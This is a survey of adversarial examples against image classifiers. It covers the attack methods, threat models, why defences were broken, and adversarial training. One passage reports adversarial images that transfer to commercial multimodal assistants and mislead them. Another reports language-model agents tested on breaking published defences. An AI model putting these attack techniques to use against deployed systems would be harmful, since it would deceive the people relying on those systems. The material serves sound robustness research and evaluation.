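# Adversarial robustness in image classification around 2018: open problems and the trade-off with clean accuracy

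## Adversarial examples and how robustness is measured

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. The best classifiers of the 2010s were deep neural networks, which learn the task from labelled pictures. By about 2013 they had begun to match people on several benchmarks. Goodfellow (2018), in the lecture *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, warns against overstating this result, because few people can name the more obscure classes (such as the dhole, an Asian wild dog) and because benchmark photographs are tidier than the ones users take with their phones.

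In the same year, two research groups found that these accurate programs were also fragile. Someone who knows how a classifier works can alter a correctly labelled picture, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that the classifier gives it a wrong label, sometimes with high confidence. The altered picture is called an adversarial example, and adversarial robustness is a classifier's ability to label such pictures correctly. Five years later, researchers still could not make classifiers very robust, and the defences that helped usually lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures.

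### The classifier, its loss and its gradient

An image classifier takes as input a list of numbers $x$, with one number per pixel for a grey image and three per pixel for a colour image, usually scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The network computes a score, called a logit, for each class. The softmax function converts the logits into positive numbers that add up to 1, which researchers treat as probabilities. The predicted label is the class with the highest probability.

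Training needs a number that measures how wrong the network is on a given picture. This number is the loss, and the usual choice is the cross-entropy

$$L(\theta, x, y) = -\log p_\theta(y \mid x),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights and $y$ for the correct label. The loss is close to 0 when the network gives the correct class a probability close to 1, and it grows without limit as that probability falls towards 0. A training step computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, that is, how fast the loss changes as each weight changes, and then moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. An attacker can use the same machinery the other way round: hold the weights fixed, compute the gradient with respect to the pixels, $\nabla_x L$, and move the pixels in the direction that raises the loss.

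Most of the experiments use one of three datasets, and the differences in image size between them are important. MNIST consists of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 grey pixels, or 784 numbers. CIFAR-10 consists of small colour photographs in ten classes, with 3,072 numbers per image. ImageNet has 1,000 classes and much larger photographs. Inception v3, a network that many of the attack papers targeted, takes each photograph as 299 by 299 pixels in three colours, or 268,203 numbers.

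### The discovery in 2013

Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) first published *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* in 2013; 2017 is the date of the online copy. They came from computer security, where spammers and malware writers had long altered their messages and programs to evade filters. Their attack uses gradient descent to lower the classifier's score. If the altered input moves beyond a set distance from the original, the attack brings it back to that distance. On MNIST, they attacked a support vector machine, a simpler kind of classifier than a neural network, that distinguished 3s from 7s. They made it classify a 3 as a 7, although the altered image looked only faintly like a 7. In a more practical test, they attacked detectors that identified malicious PDF files by counting keywords. Adding five to ten keywords was almost always enough to get a malicious file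 past a linear detector.

The neural networks in that study looked much harder to fool because their scores were almost flat far from the boundary between the classes. The gradient there was close to zero, so the attack stalled at the start. When Biggio and colleagues added a term that drew the attack towards known harmless files, it worked on the neural networks too.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) then studied deep image networks in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They searched for the smallest change to an image, measured by Euclidean distance, that would make a network return a label they had chosen. They found such a change for every image they tried, on every network. In their best-known illustration, AlexNet, the leading ImageNet network of the time, labels assorted photographs correctly but labels a near-identical copy of each one "ostrich". The paper also introduced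 the term "adversarial examples".

Adversarial changes cause errors because of their direction, not because of a general sensitivity to noise. On MNIST, Szegedy and colleagues reduced one network's accuracy to 0% with changes whose typical size was 0.063 per pixel. Random noise about sixteen times as large made the digits hardly readable to a person but still left accuracy at 51%.

### Threat models and norm balls

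Calling a classifier "robust" means little without specifying what it is robust against. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) borrow the concept of a threat model from computer security. A threat model describes the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities.

The main distinction by goal is between untargeted attacks, which succeed with any wrong label, and targeted attacks, which must produce a particular one. The difference is large on ImageNet, where an untargeted attack can succeed by changing the label from one breed of sled dog to another. The attacker's knowledge of the model ranges from everything, including the weights, in white-box attacks to little or nothing in black-box attacks. Goodfellow complains that authors use "black box" for many different levels of access, from no contact with the model to unlimited queries that return full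 probabilities.

In nearly all of this literature, the attacker can change any pixel as long as the total change $\delta$ keeps the image within a distance $\epsilon$ of the original. The images within that distance form a norm ball, whose shape depends on the distance measure. The table gives the four usual measures and the size of two changes to an MNIST digit under each.

| Norm | What it measures | Every pixel shifted by 0.1 | One pixel turned from black to white |
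|---|---|---|---|
| $L_0$ | number of pixels changed | 784 | 1 |
| $L_1$ | sum of the absolute changes | 78.4 | 1 |
| $L_2$ | Euclidean length of the change | 2.8 | 1 |
| $L_\infty$ | largest change to any pixel | 0.1 | 1 |

Only $L_\infty$ counts the faint change to the whole picture as the smaller of the two.

Researchers use norm balls mostly to avoid labelling altered pictures by hand. Scoring a classifier on these pictures requires the right label for each one, and an attack can produce millions, so paying people to look at them all is slow and expensive. If an altered picture is close enough to a test picture whose label is known, researchers can assume that it has the same label. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) already described their procedure in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* as copying labels from nearby points. In his 2018 lecture, Goodfellow calls it a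 misconception that the changes should be imperceptible. He says that $\epsilon$ should be as large as possible without changing the true class, because a larger ball tests more of the space of possible pictures.

The same argument favours $L_\infty$. Goodfellow compared MNIST digits with one another (leaving out the 1s, many of which look like 7s) and found a 4 and a 9 only 2.83 apart in $L_2$. Random noise of up to 0.3 per pixel moves a 4 by 4.8 in $L_2$, yet it is still plainly a 4. An $L_2$ ball wide enough to include the harmless noise would therefore also include images of a different digit. In $L_\infty$, the noise measures 0.3, which is less than the 0.76 between the closest pair of different digits. These results come from pen strokes on a blank background, and it is less clear how well they apply to photographs.

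The usual $L_\infty$ limits are 0.3 for MNIST, 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet. The fractions are used because pixels in an ordinary image file take whole values from 0 to 255. MNIST allows a far larger $\epsilon$ because nearly all its pixels are either black or white. Even there, $\epsilon$ can't be too large. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) points out that an attacker who can change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn every image into the same grey square.

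With the ball fixed, two numbers describe a classifier $f$. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test pictures that it labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it labels correctly whatever the attacker does within the ball:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ \min_{\|\delta\|\le \epsilon}\ \mathbf{1}\big[f(x_i+\delta)=y_i\big].$$

The bracket is 1 if the label is correct and 0 if it is wrong, so a single successful $\delta$ makes the picture count as an error. Since the attacker may leave a picture unchanged, robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy.

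Nobody can compute the minimum exactly for networks of useful size. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard of defences, note that the problem is NP-hard (in general intractable, as far as anyone knows) even for single-layer networks. In practice, researchers run an attack and count the pictures that the network still classifies correctly. This gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy, because a stronger attack may cause the network to misclassify more of them. The reliability of a published figure therefore depends on the strength of the attack used.

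### Why tiny changes add up

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that adversarial examples arise because deep networks are too linear. Others had blamed the networks' extreme nonlinearity, and Szegedy and colleagues had guessed that adversarial examples sit in rare pockets scattered densely through the space of images, like the rational numbers among the reals.

Take the simplest classifier there is, one that computes a score $w^\top x + b$, with one weight per pixel, and picks a class by the score's sign. An attacker who may move each pixel by at most $\epsilon$ does best to move it up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative. Each pixel then contributes $\epsilon|w_i|$ and nothing cancels, so the score shifts by

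$$\epsilon \sum_{i=1}^{n} |w_i| = \epsilon\, m\, n,$$

where $m$ is the average absolute weight and $n$ the number of inputs. The largest change to any pixel stays at $\epsilon$ however big the picture is, while the effect on the score grows with $n$.

Suppose the weights have an average size of 0.01 and $\epsilon$ is 4/255, about 0.016. The attack then moves the score by 0.12 on an MNIST digit with 784 inputs, and by 42 on an ImageNet picture with 268,203 inputs. Random noise of the same size per pixel pushes the score up about as often as down. If the weights are all equal in size, the noise typically moves the ImageNet score by only 0.08, about 500 times less than the attack does. This explains the contrast Szegedy and colleagues had seen between noise and adversarial changes. The comparison assumes that the average size of the weights stays the same as pictures grow, which may not be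 true in real training.

Goodfellow and colleagues trained a linear model to distinguish MNIST 3s from 7s. It misclassified 1.6% of clean digits, and 99% after the worst-case perturbation with $\epsilon = 0.25$.

Deep networks are not linear, but their designers build them from nearly linear parts because such networks are easier to train. If a network behaves almost linearly close to a given picture, the input gradient plays the part of $w$, and the best single move is

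$$x' = x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big).$$

This is the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, which requires one gradient computation. With $\epsilon = 0.25$, it raised the error of a maxout network, a standard deep model of the day, to 89.4% on MNIST, and the network's average confidence in its wrong answers was 97.6%. On ImageNet, an $\epsilon$ of 0.007 changed the label GoogLeNet gave a photograph.

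The fact that such a crude method works at all is good evidence for the linear account. Carlini and Wagner (2016) provided more in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*. They moved in a straight line from a picture to its adversarial counterpart and found that the logit of the wrong class rose almost linearly along the way. But the account is incomplete, because Mądry and colleagues later found adversarial changes that point against the gradient at the original picture, which cannot happen if the loss is linear throughout the ball.

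### Stronger attacks

If the loss curves within the ball, one large step may overshoot, and several small steps will do better. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, repeated the FGSM step at a small size, clipping the pixels after each step so that none strayed more than $\epsilon$ from its original value. Mądry and colleagues started the same procedure from a random point in the ball and made it the standard under the name projected gradient descent, or PGD:

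$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{\epsilon}\Big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\big)\Big).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi_\epsilon$ moves any point outside the ball to the nearest point inside it. The attack increases the loss, despite being called projected gradient descent. On MNIST they used 40 steps of size 0.01. On CIFAR-10 they trained against 7 steps of size 2/255 and used 20 steps for their hardest test.

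Gradient methods can get stuck at a poor local maximum of the loss, so Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD 100,000 times on each of several pictures. The runs ended at many different points, but the final losses were all similar, so they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better than PGD. Their experiments support this for the networks they tested, but it does not follow for a network whose gradients carry little information, like the flat gradients that had stalled Biggio's attack.

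The Carlini–Wagner attack searches for the smallest change that produces a chosen label, as Szegedy and colleagues had done, rather than searching within a fixed radius. It minimises the sum of two terms. The first is the size of the change. The second measures how far the target class's logit is below the highest logit among the other classes, and it is zero once the target's logit is the highest. A constant $c$ weights the second term. If $c$ is too small, the attack fails, and if it is too large, the change is larger than necessary, so the method searches for a value in between. Using logits helps because softmax probabilities can be so close to 0 or 1 that their gradients vanish.

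When Carlini and Wagner attacked Inception v3 with randomly chosen target labels, FGSM reached the target for 2% of images, whatever the value of $\epsilon$, while their own attack always succeeded. The $L_\infty$ version of their attack could produce any chosen label by altering only the lowest bit of each pixel, a change too small to see. Testing the network with targeted FGSM alone would have made it seem nearly secure.

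### Transfer between models

Keeping a model secret gives it little protection against these attacks, even though they all need the gradient. This is because adversarial examples transfer, meaning that a picture made to fool one model often fools another.

Szegedy and colleagues tested whether adversarial examples made for one network also fool others. They split the MNIST training images into two halves and trained separate networks on them. They then made adversarial examples for one network and enlarged the changes to a typical size of 0.1 per pixel. A network with a different architecture trained on the same half misclassified 98% of these examples, and a network trained on the other half misclassified 43%. Random noise of the same size caused error rates below 3%.

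Goodfellow and colleagues used the linear account to explain why adversarial examples transfer between models. They argued that models that learn the same task end up with similar weights, so a direction that hurts one tends to hurt the others. When the maxout network and a plain linear classifier both erred, they predicted the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. When a strongly nonlinear model replaced the linear one, the figure was 54.3%. Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that the linear account explains a good part of the transfer, but not all of it.

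Because adversarial examples can transfer between models, an attacker can mount a black-box attack by training a substitute model, crafting examples against it, and sending them to the target. Biggio and colleagues did this in 2013 with a substitute trained on only 100 files, and their attack worked almost as well as one with full knowledge of the detector. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) reports transfer even between different kinds of model, such as decision trees and support vector machines, though examples from other kinds of model were comparatively ineffective against deep networks.

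In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) found that untargeted examples transferred easily between ImageNet models, while targeted ones almost never kept their intended label. Targeted examples kept it more often when they were made by attacking several substitute models at once. Examples made this way also fooled Clarifai.com, a commercial service whose model the researchers had never seen. The method still worked in 2026, when *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* described images, made on a set of public image-and-text models, that misled that year's closed commercial assistants. In *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026), GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 all describe an altered image of a panda as a dog.

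### What was open in 2018

Szegedy and colleagues had asked at the outset how a network that does so well on new images can fail on near-copies of them. By 2018 some researchers suspected that the weakness was inherent in deep learning, or even in any classifier with so many inputs. Goodfellow and colleagues had attributed it to the choice of models that are easy to train and therefore easy to fool, a choice that better training methods might one day undo. Mądry and colleagues were more hopeful, and thought that training large enough networks on PGD examples might make them secure.

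In 2014, training on adversarial examples had slightly improved clean accuracy on MNIST, but by 2018, Goodfellow observes, the strongest defences tended to reduce it. Whether a defence is worth that loss depends on how often attacks occur. He calculated that adversarial logit pairing, an ImageNet defence, was worth using only if at least 7.1% of input images were adversarial. That figure relied on a measured robust accuracy that a better attack might lower. Nobody knew whether the loss of clean accuracy was unavoidable or a shortcoming of the existing methods.

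It was also unclear whether norm balls were the right test. By 2018 Goodfellow, who had done as much as anyone to establish them, called them a toy game, useful for basic research but irrelevant to most practical security. Carlini and colleagues conceded that passing the test is little evidence of robustness to realistic attacks, but thought a model that fails it will almost certainly fail against them too.

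## Which defences held up under testing

Measured robust accuracy is only an upper bound on true robust accuracy, since an attack may miss adversarial examples that exist. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) point out in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that a defender has to show that no attack can work, because a single successful method is enough to break the defence.

Clean accuracy is an average, so a few hundred random pictures are enough to estimate it, but random sampling reveals very little about the worst case. Carlini and colleagues calculate that if a system fails one time in a billion, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing the failure. Some defences come with a mathematical proof of their worst-case performance, but in 2018 these proofs covered only small changes to an image and rarely worked for networks big enough for ImageNet.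 Otherwise, people had to judge a defence by the attacks that had failed against it so far.

### The first failures

Researchers first tried methods they already used to stop networks from memorising their training data. According to Goodfellow, dropout, which switches off random units during training, gives no protection. Weight decay, which penalises large weights, helps only when it is strong enough to substantially reduce clean accuracy. Training on FGSM examples protected a network against FGSM but not against attacks that used more computation.

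Defensive distillation worked far better against existing attacks, cutting their success rate from about 95% to 0.5%. The defender trains one network and then trains a second on the first one's output probabilities, with the softmax set to a high "temperature" that evens the probabilities out. At test time the temperature returns to normal, and the logits are then so large that the gradient of the loss nearly vanishes. But the Carlini–Wagner attack, which works on the logits, succeeded every time.

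Goodfellow calls this pattern gradient masking: the attacker loses a useful gradient, while the errors stay where they were.

Other groups tried to detect and reject adversarial images instead of labelling them correctly. In 2017 Carlini and Wagner got past ten such detectors. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) explain why the detectors had seemed to work. Any fixed attack produces images with statistical regularities that a detector can learn, but an attacker who knows the detector can tailor the images to it, leaving no fixed pattern to learn. As of July 2018, Gilmer and colleagues counted 18 defences that Carlini, Wagner and Athalye had shown to be less robust than reported, including seven from a single conference.

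### Nine defences from one conference

Athalye and colleagues tested all nine papers accepted at ICLR 2018, one of the main machine learning conferences, that claimed robustness to white-box attacks without offering a proof. One of the nine described a way to detect adversarial examples, which its authors did not intend as a defence. The team attacked each method within the limits its authors had set. Rebuilding the defences took five times as long as attacking them.

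Seven of the nine defences relied on obfuscated gradients, Athalye and colleagues' term for gradient masking that results from how a defence is built. Their attacks broke six of the seven completely and the other partly. Where a defence was originally combined with adversarial training, the table gives its accuracy under attack without that training.

| Defence | What it does | Dataset and limit | Accuracy left | Gradient problem |
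|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | turns each pixel value into a string of 0s and 1s | CIFAR-10, $L_\infty$ 0.031 | 0% | shattered |
| Input transformations | crops, compresses or rebuilds the picture | ImageNet, normalised $L_2$ 0.005 | 0% | shattered |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | flags pictures by their distances to neighbouring ones | CIFAR-10, $L_\infty$ 0.031 | 5% | shattered |
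| Stochastic activation pruning | switches off units at random | CIFAR-10, $L_\infty$ 0.031 | 0% | stochastic |
| Random resizing and padding | rescales the picture and adds a border, both at random | ImageNet, $L_\infty$ 0.031 | 0% | stochastic |
| PixelDefend | moves the picture towards more probable ones | CIFAR-10, $L_\infty$ 0.031 | 9% | vanishing |
| Defense-GAN | swaps the picture for the nearest one that an image generator can make | MNIST, normalised $L_2$ 0.005 | 55% | vanishing |
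| PGD adversarial training | trains on PGD examples | CIFAR-10, $L_\infty$ 0.031 | 47% | none found |
| Cascade adversarial training | also trains on examples made against an earlier network | CIFAR-10, $L_\infty$ 0.015 | 15% | none found |

Only PGD adversarial training and cascade adversarial training proved as robust as originally claimed. The claim for cascade adversarial training was modest because it had already been tested with a strong attack. PGD adversarial training keeps more than 70% accuracy at the same perturbation limit of 0.015.

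### How a gradient can mislead

Gradients are called shattered when they do not exist or point the wrong way. Thermometer encoding with ten levels, for example, turns a pixel value of 0.66 into 1111110000. A small change, such as to 0.67, usually leaves the code the same, so the slope is zero almost everywhere and a gradient attack has no direction to follow. A slightly larger change flips a digit, and the network's output can then change as much as it would without the encoding.

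Athalye and colleagues get round this with backward pass differentiable approximation, or BPDA. They run the defended network as it is, but when they compute the gradient they replace the troublesome step with a smooth function that resembles it. Many defences consist of a clean-up step $g$ placed in front of an ordinary classifier $f$, and since $g$ returns nearly the same picture it receives, the attacker can pretend that it does nothing:

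$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\big|_{x=\hat{x}} \approx \nabla_x f(x)\big|_{x=g(\hat{x})}.$$

BPDA's gradient is slightly wrong at every step, so the attack needs more steps. Thermometer encoding kept 50% accuracy against the attack in its original paper, but only 1% against BPDA, even with the allowed change to the image halved. Combining the encoding with adversarial training had given 80% accuracy. BPDA reduced this to 30%, which is lower than PGD adversarial training achieves without the encoding. The network had trained on examples from the weaker attack, which did not prepare it for the stronger one.

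Stochastic gradients come from defences that make random choices each time they process a picture. The gradient from one run belongs to a network that will be slightly different on the next run, so an attack that follows it ends up fitted to one random draw. The remedy is expectation over transformation, or EOT, which averages the gradient over many draws $t$ of the random choice:

$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_{t}\, f(t(x)) = \mathbb{E}_{t}\, \nabla_x f(t(x)).$$

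Xie and colleagues, who proposed random resizing and padding, tested it against an attack on a small, fixed set of random patterns, which left 32.8% accuracy. They dismissed an attack over a larger set as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues reduced the accuracy to 0.0% using expectation over transformation (EOT), which averages gradients over random transformations, even though they counted an attack as successful only if the classifier got the picture wrong ten times out of ten. Averaging ten gradients per step was enough to defeat stochastic activation pruning.

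Long calculations can make gradients vanish or explode. PixelDefend and Defense-GAN both run an optimisation loop before classifying an image, and the gradient through that loop is a product with one factor per round. A hundred factors of 0.9 multiply to about 0.00003, and a hundred factors of 1.1 to about 14,000, and neither is useful to an attacker. BPDA skips the loop when computing the gradient, and it reduced PixelDefend's accuracy under attack from the reported 46% to 9%.

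Defense-GAN is the defence that Athalye and colleagues only partly broke. They searched over the generator's inputs rather than over pixels, so every candidate was an image the generator could produce and a perfect clean-up step would leave unchanged. Against that ideal version of the defence, the attack always succeeded. The real clean-up step is imperfect and alters even those images, which defeats the attack, so Defense-GAN held up better than it would have with a perfect clean-up step. The best alternative attack succeeded 45% of the time.

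### Five warning signs

An attacker with more freedom or more knowledge should never do worse, since he can always ignore the extra. Gilmer and colleagues call it "hardness inversion" when a paper reports higher robustness against the more powerful attacker, and they treat it as a sign that an attack got stuck. Athalye and colleagues list five symptoms of a masked gradient, most of which are inversions of this sort:

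- One-step attacks succeed more often than iterative ones.
- Black-box attacks succeed more often than white-box ones.
- Attacks with no limit on the size of the change still fail on some pictures. (An unlimited attacker can replace the whole picture, so he should always win. Defense-GAN's authors ran such an attack and it succeeded less than 5% of the time on their strongest model.)
- Random sampling inside the ball, with 100,000 points or more, finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed.
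- A larger ball does not raise the success rate.

They warned that the list might not catch every case, but many later authors treated passing it as sufficient. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) found a defence that passes all five checks and still fails. The defence, parametric noise injection, adds random noise inside an adversarially trained network and learns how much to add. On 100 ImageNet classes with $\epsilon = 4/255$, accuracy against ten-step PGD was 50.94% without the noise and 60.60% with it. When the attack averaged 25 gradients per step, the noisy network's accuracy fell to 44.50%, so the noise had made the network less robust even though ordinary PGD had shown an improvement.

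### The case of adversarial logit pairing

Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, set out to learn whether PGD adversarial training, which had worked on small pictures, would also work on ImageNet. Each run took about six days on 53 machines. With changes of up to 16/255 and an attacker who aimed for a chosen label, the trained network kept only 3.9% accuracy. They then added a penalty to the training loss $J$:

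$$J(\theta) + \lambda\, \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \big\| z(x_i) - z(\tilde{x}_i) \big\|^2 .$$

Here $z(x_i)$ and $z(\tilde{x}_i)$ are the logits of a clean picture and its adversarial version, $m$ is the number of pairs in a training batch, and $\lambda$ is the weight of the penalty. Adversarial training trains the network to put both pictures in the same class, and the penalty adds the information that they are versions of the same picture. Robust accuracy rose to 27.9% against attacks of at most ten steps.

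On 22 June 2018 Goodfellow described logit pairing as the state of the art. The following month Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, reported that the network kept only 0.6% accuracy under attack. They used an existing attack, PGD, on the code and trained network that Kannan and colleagues had published. When they raised the number of steps from 20 to 100, accuracy dropped sharply. They then ran their own implementation of PGD for up to 1,000 steps. It produced the label they wanted on 98.6% of pictures, and when any wrong label would do, the network got 0.1% right. Their plots of the loss around test pictures show a bumpier surface than an ordinary network has, which slows an attack but does not stop it.

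Kannan and colleagues accepted this result but replied that the figures in their paper came from other networks, which they had not released. Strictly, then, the 0.6% result shows only that the released model fails, and the paper's figures remain untested. The result also invalidates Goodfellow's calculation that the defence is worth using once 7.1% of inputs are adversarial. Kannan and colleagues had measured 0.7% accuracy under attack for an ordinary network. The defended model does about as badly under attack and is less accurate on clean images, so it is not worth using at any rate of attack.

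Clean logit pairing and logit squeezing, two related defences that need less computation, failed under a stronger attack in October. Clean logit pairing penalises differences between the logits of random pairs of clean pictures, and logit squeezing penalises large logits. Goodfellow had called both promising in June because they don't train on adversarial examples and so don't tie the network to one kind of attack. In *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) attacked both on MNIST using PGD with a tuned step size, 200 steps and 10,000 restarts per picture. Accuracy under attack dropped from 62.4% to 4.1% for clean logit pairing and from 70.6% to 5.0% for logit squeezing. A gradient-free attack, which many people would have used to check for gradient masking, still left them at 44.8% and 54.1%.

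Adversarial logit pairing itself did a little better. When half the training images were adversarial, adding the penalty gained between 1.7 and 4.1 points on the three datasets that Mosbach and colleagues used, though they were not sure the gains were real. When all the training images were adversarial, the penalty made almost no difference or did harm.

### Better tests

In February 2019 Carlini and colleagues published guidelines for testing defences. The group included Athalye, who like Carlini had broken many defences, and Goodfellow, Kurakin and Mądry, who had built some. They mainly ask for an adaptive attack, which means that once a defence is final, its developers should work out why existing attacks fail on it and design one that succeeds. They see very little value in testing with standard attacks at default settings, because researchers tuned those attacks on older defences.

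Much of the advice from Carlini and colleagues reads like lessons from 2018. They advise researchers to check that doubling the number of attack steps does not raise the success rate, to release the same model they tested, and to score each picture by the attack that does best on it. If two attacks each fool a network on a different half of the pictures, each alone gives a robust accuracy of 50%, although every picture has an adversarial example and the true figure is zero. Carlini and colleagues call their checklist "neither necessary nor sufficient" and ask readers not to follow it mechanically. Some of the strongest defences they knew of did not satisfy every item on it.

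Few authors are keen to break their own defences. In 2020 Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein introduced AutoAttack, which leaves authors less room for choice because it runs four attacks with fixed settings. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their step size automatically. According to Habibi, Ziu and colleagues (2026), in *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, these attacks start with a step of $2\epsilon$. At fixed checkpoints, they halve the step if too few recent moves have raised the loss or if the highest loss found has stopped rising, then resume from the point with the highest loss. One version uses the cross-entropy loss. The other uses a ratio of differences between logits, which stays the same if all the logits are multiplied by the same factor, so the scaling behind defensive distillation has no effect on it. The third attack looks for the smallest change that moves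 the image into another class. The fourth, Square Attack, randomly changes patches of the image without using gradients.

Talluri (2026) reports in *AUTO-ART*, a survey of evaluation methods, that Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 defended models and measured lower robust accuracy than published in all but one case, often by more than ten points. AutoAttack became the standard test on the RobustBench leaderboard, but it cannot adapt to individual defences because it uses the same settings for all of them. Talluri also describes a later attack that outperformed AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models by splitting up a loss in which one term dominated the other.

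The old problems were still appearing in 2025. One study in Talluri's survey found masked gradients in TRADES, a popular variant of adversarial training, at certain training settings. Another examined diffusion purification, in which an image-generating model adds noise to a picture and then removes it, to try to remove the adversarial change too. The method's randomness and long loop are two of the features that had misled testers in 2018. Its robustness collapsed, even with a majority vote over several runs, once attackers computed the gradient through the loop correctly and drew enough random samples. A further study found bugs in three established programs for verifying networks, so proofs need checking too.

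AI agents may take over some of the work of breaking defences. In 2025, Carlini and other colleagues tested language-model agents on this task. The best agent broke 75% of defences written up as tidy exercises but only 13% of those in researchers' original code, where a stronger language model broke 21%. These results probably understate what current agents can do.

### A 2026 claim without adversarial training

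In September 2026 Habibi and colleagues reported 76.63% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, at the usual perturbation limit of 8/255, for a network that had never trained on adversarial examples. Its clean accuracy was 86.81%. The robust accuracy is slightly higher than that of the best adversarially trained networks they list. The network's units behave like coupled oscillators that synchronize with one another. It first learns to predict one altered view of a picture from another, and then learns the labels. The defence is randomized because the oscillators start from random positions.

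Habibi and colleagues used the version of AutoAttack for randomized models, which runs only the two PGD attacks of AutoAttack's four, and averaged 20 gradients per step. The score is the mean of five separately trained networks. They also ran several checks for gradient masking. Square Attack, which uses no gradients, left accuracy at 81.81% on its own. This was higher than under the gradient attacks, as expected if the gradients are not masked. Accuracy under PGD fell from 79.80% after 10 steps to 76.10% after 100, as expected if the gradients carry information, though it was still falling slowly when the test stopped.

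Habibi and colleagues also tested the oscillator network on adversarial images made against a standard ResNet-50. It classified 70.59% of them correctly, a lower accuracy than under the white-box attacks. These images came from the same norm ball, so robust accuracy is at most 70.59%, and it is lower still if the white-box attacks fool the network on different images. A black-box attack that beats a white-box one is the second warning sign on the 2018 list. Thermometer encoding had shown it too, with 80% accuracy under its authors' own attack, 67% on transferred examples and 30% under an attack suited to the defence. Habibi and colleagues acknowledge that stronger adaptive attacks may lower their figure.

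Habibi and colleagues' main comparison offers less support than it appears to. The best earlier score they cite under this protocol is 71.29%, from a diffusion purification method. The robustness of that kind of defence had collapsed the year before, which suggests the protocol can overestimate robustness by a wide margin. The results are also unstable. Raising the dimension of each oscillator from 2 to 4 increased clean accuracy to 92.06% but reduced robust accuracy to 0.03%. The appendix lists two runs with identical settings, one at 75.85% and the other at 30.13%.

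One result in their favour is that a version of the network with the randomness switched off scored 76.81%, so random noise alone cannot be hiding the errors, as it did in parametric noise injection. The repeated oscillator updates might still be distorting the gradient. This would be easier to test on the version without randomness, because an attacker would not have to average over noise and could run all four parts of AutoAttack, followed by an attack designed for the oscillators.

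## The view that larger networks and worst-case training would solve the problem

PGD adversarial training was the strongest defence whose original claims held up in the 2018 tests by Athalye and colleagues. Mądry and colleagues, who designed it, ended their 2017 paper with the hope that robust deep networks "may be within current reach". They published their code and invited other researchers to attack the networks they had trained. They saw security against small changes as an optimisation problem that existing methods could solve surprisingly well, and they expected larger networks to bring most of the improvement still needed.

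### The min-max objective

Ordinary training looks for weights that make the loss small on average. Mądry and colleagues look for weights that make the worst loss in each picture's norm ball small on average:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over labelled pictures from the distribution $D$. The attacker solves the inner maximum by finding the change $\delta$ that raises the loss most for fixed weights, and the trainer solves the outer minimum by choosing weights so that even the worst change does little harm. Objectives of this form go back to the statistician Abraham Wald, who was publishing on them by 1939.

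A low value of this objective protects against attacks that nobody has invented yet. If the highest cross-entropy loss in the ball around an image is below $\log 2$, the correct class has a probability above one half everywhere in the ball, so no permitted perturbation can change the predicted label.

Nobody can solve either the inner maximization or the outer minimization exactly for a deep network. Earlier authors had judged the inner maximization intractable and replaced the loss with a linear approximation, which leads to FGSM. Mądry and colleagues used several PGD steps instead, then checked how close these came to the worst case.

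### One round of training

On CIFAR-10, one round goes as follows:

1. Draw a batch of labelled training pictures.
2. Move each picture to a random point in its norm ball, so that no pixel changes by more than 8/255.
3. Keep the weights fixed and take seven PGD steps of size 2/255.
4. Take an ordinary training step on the weights, using the altered pictures with their original labels.

Each weight update makes the altered images out of date, so the next round starts again from clean ones. Each attack step needs its own forward and backward pass through the network, so training with a seven-step attack takes eight such passes where ordinary training takes one. This extra computation helps explain why nobody had run PGD training on ImageNet before Kannan and colleagues did so in 2018.

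It isn't obvious that step 4 is legitimate, because changing the weights also changes which $\delta$ is worst. Danskin's theorem, a classic result in optimisation, implies that for a smooth loss the gradient at the worst $\delta$ still gives a direction that lowers the maximum. Two of the theorem's conditions fail here. The networks use ReLU units, which output $\max(0, z)$ and so have a kink at zero, and PGD finds only local maxima. Mądry and colleagues argue that training will almost never land exactly on a kink, and that a local maximum is the true maximum of some smaller region, so the step still makes progress against that example. In their experiments, the loss on adversarial training examples did fall steadily.

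### How close PGD comes to the worst case

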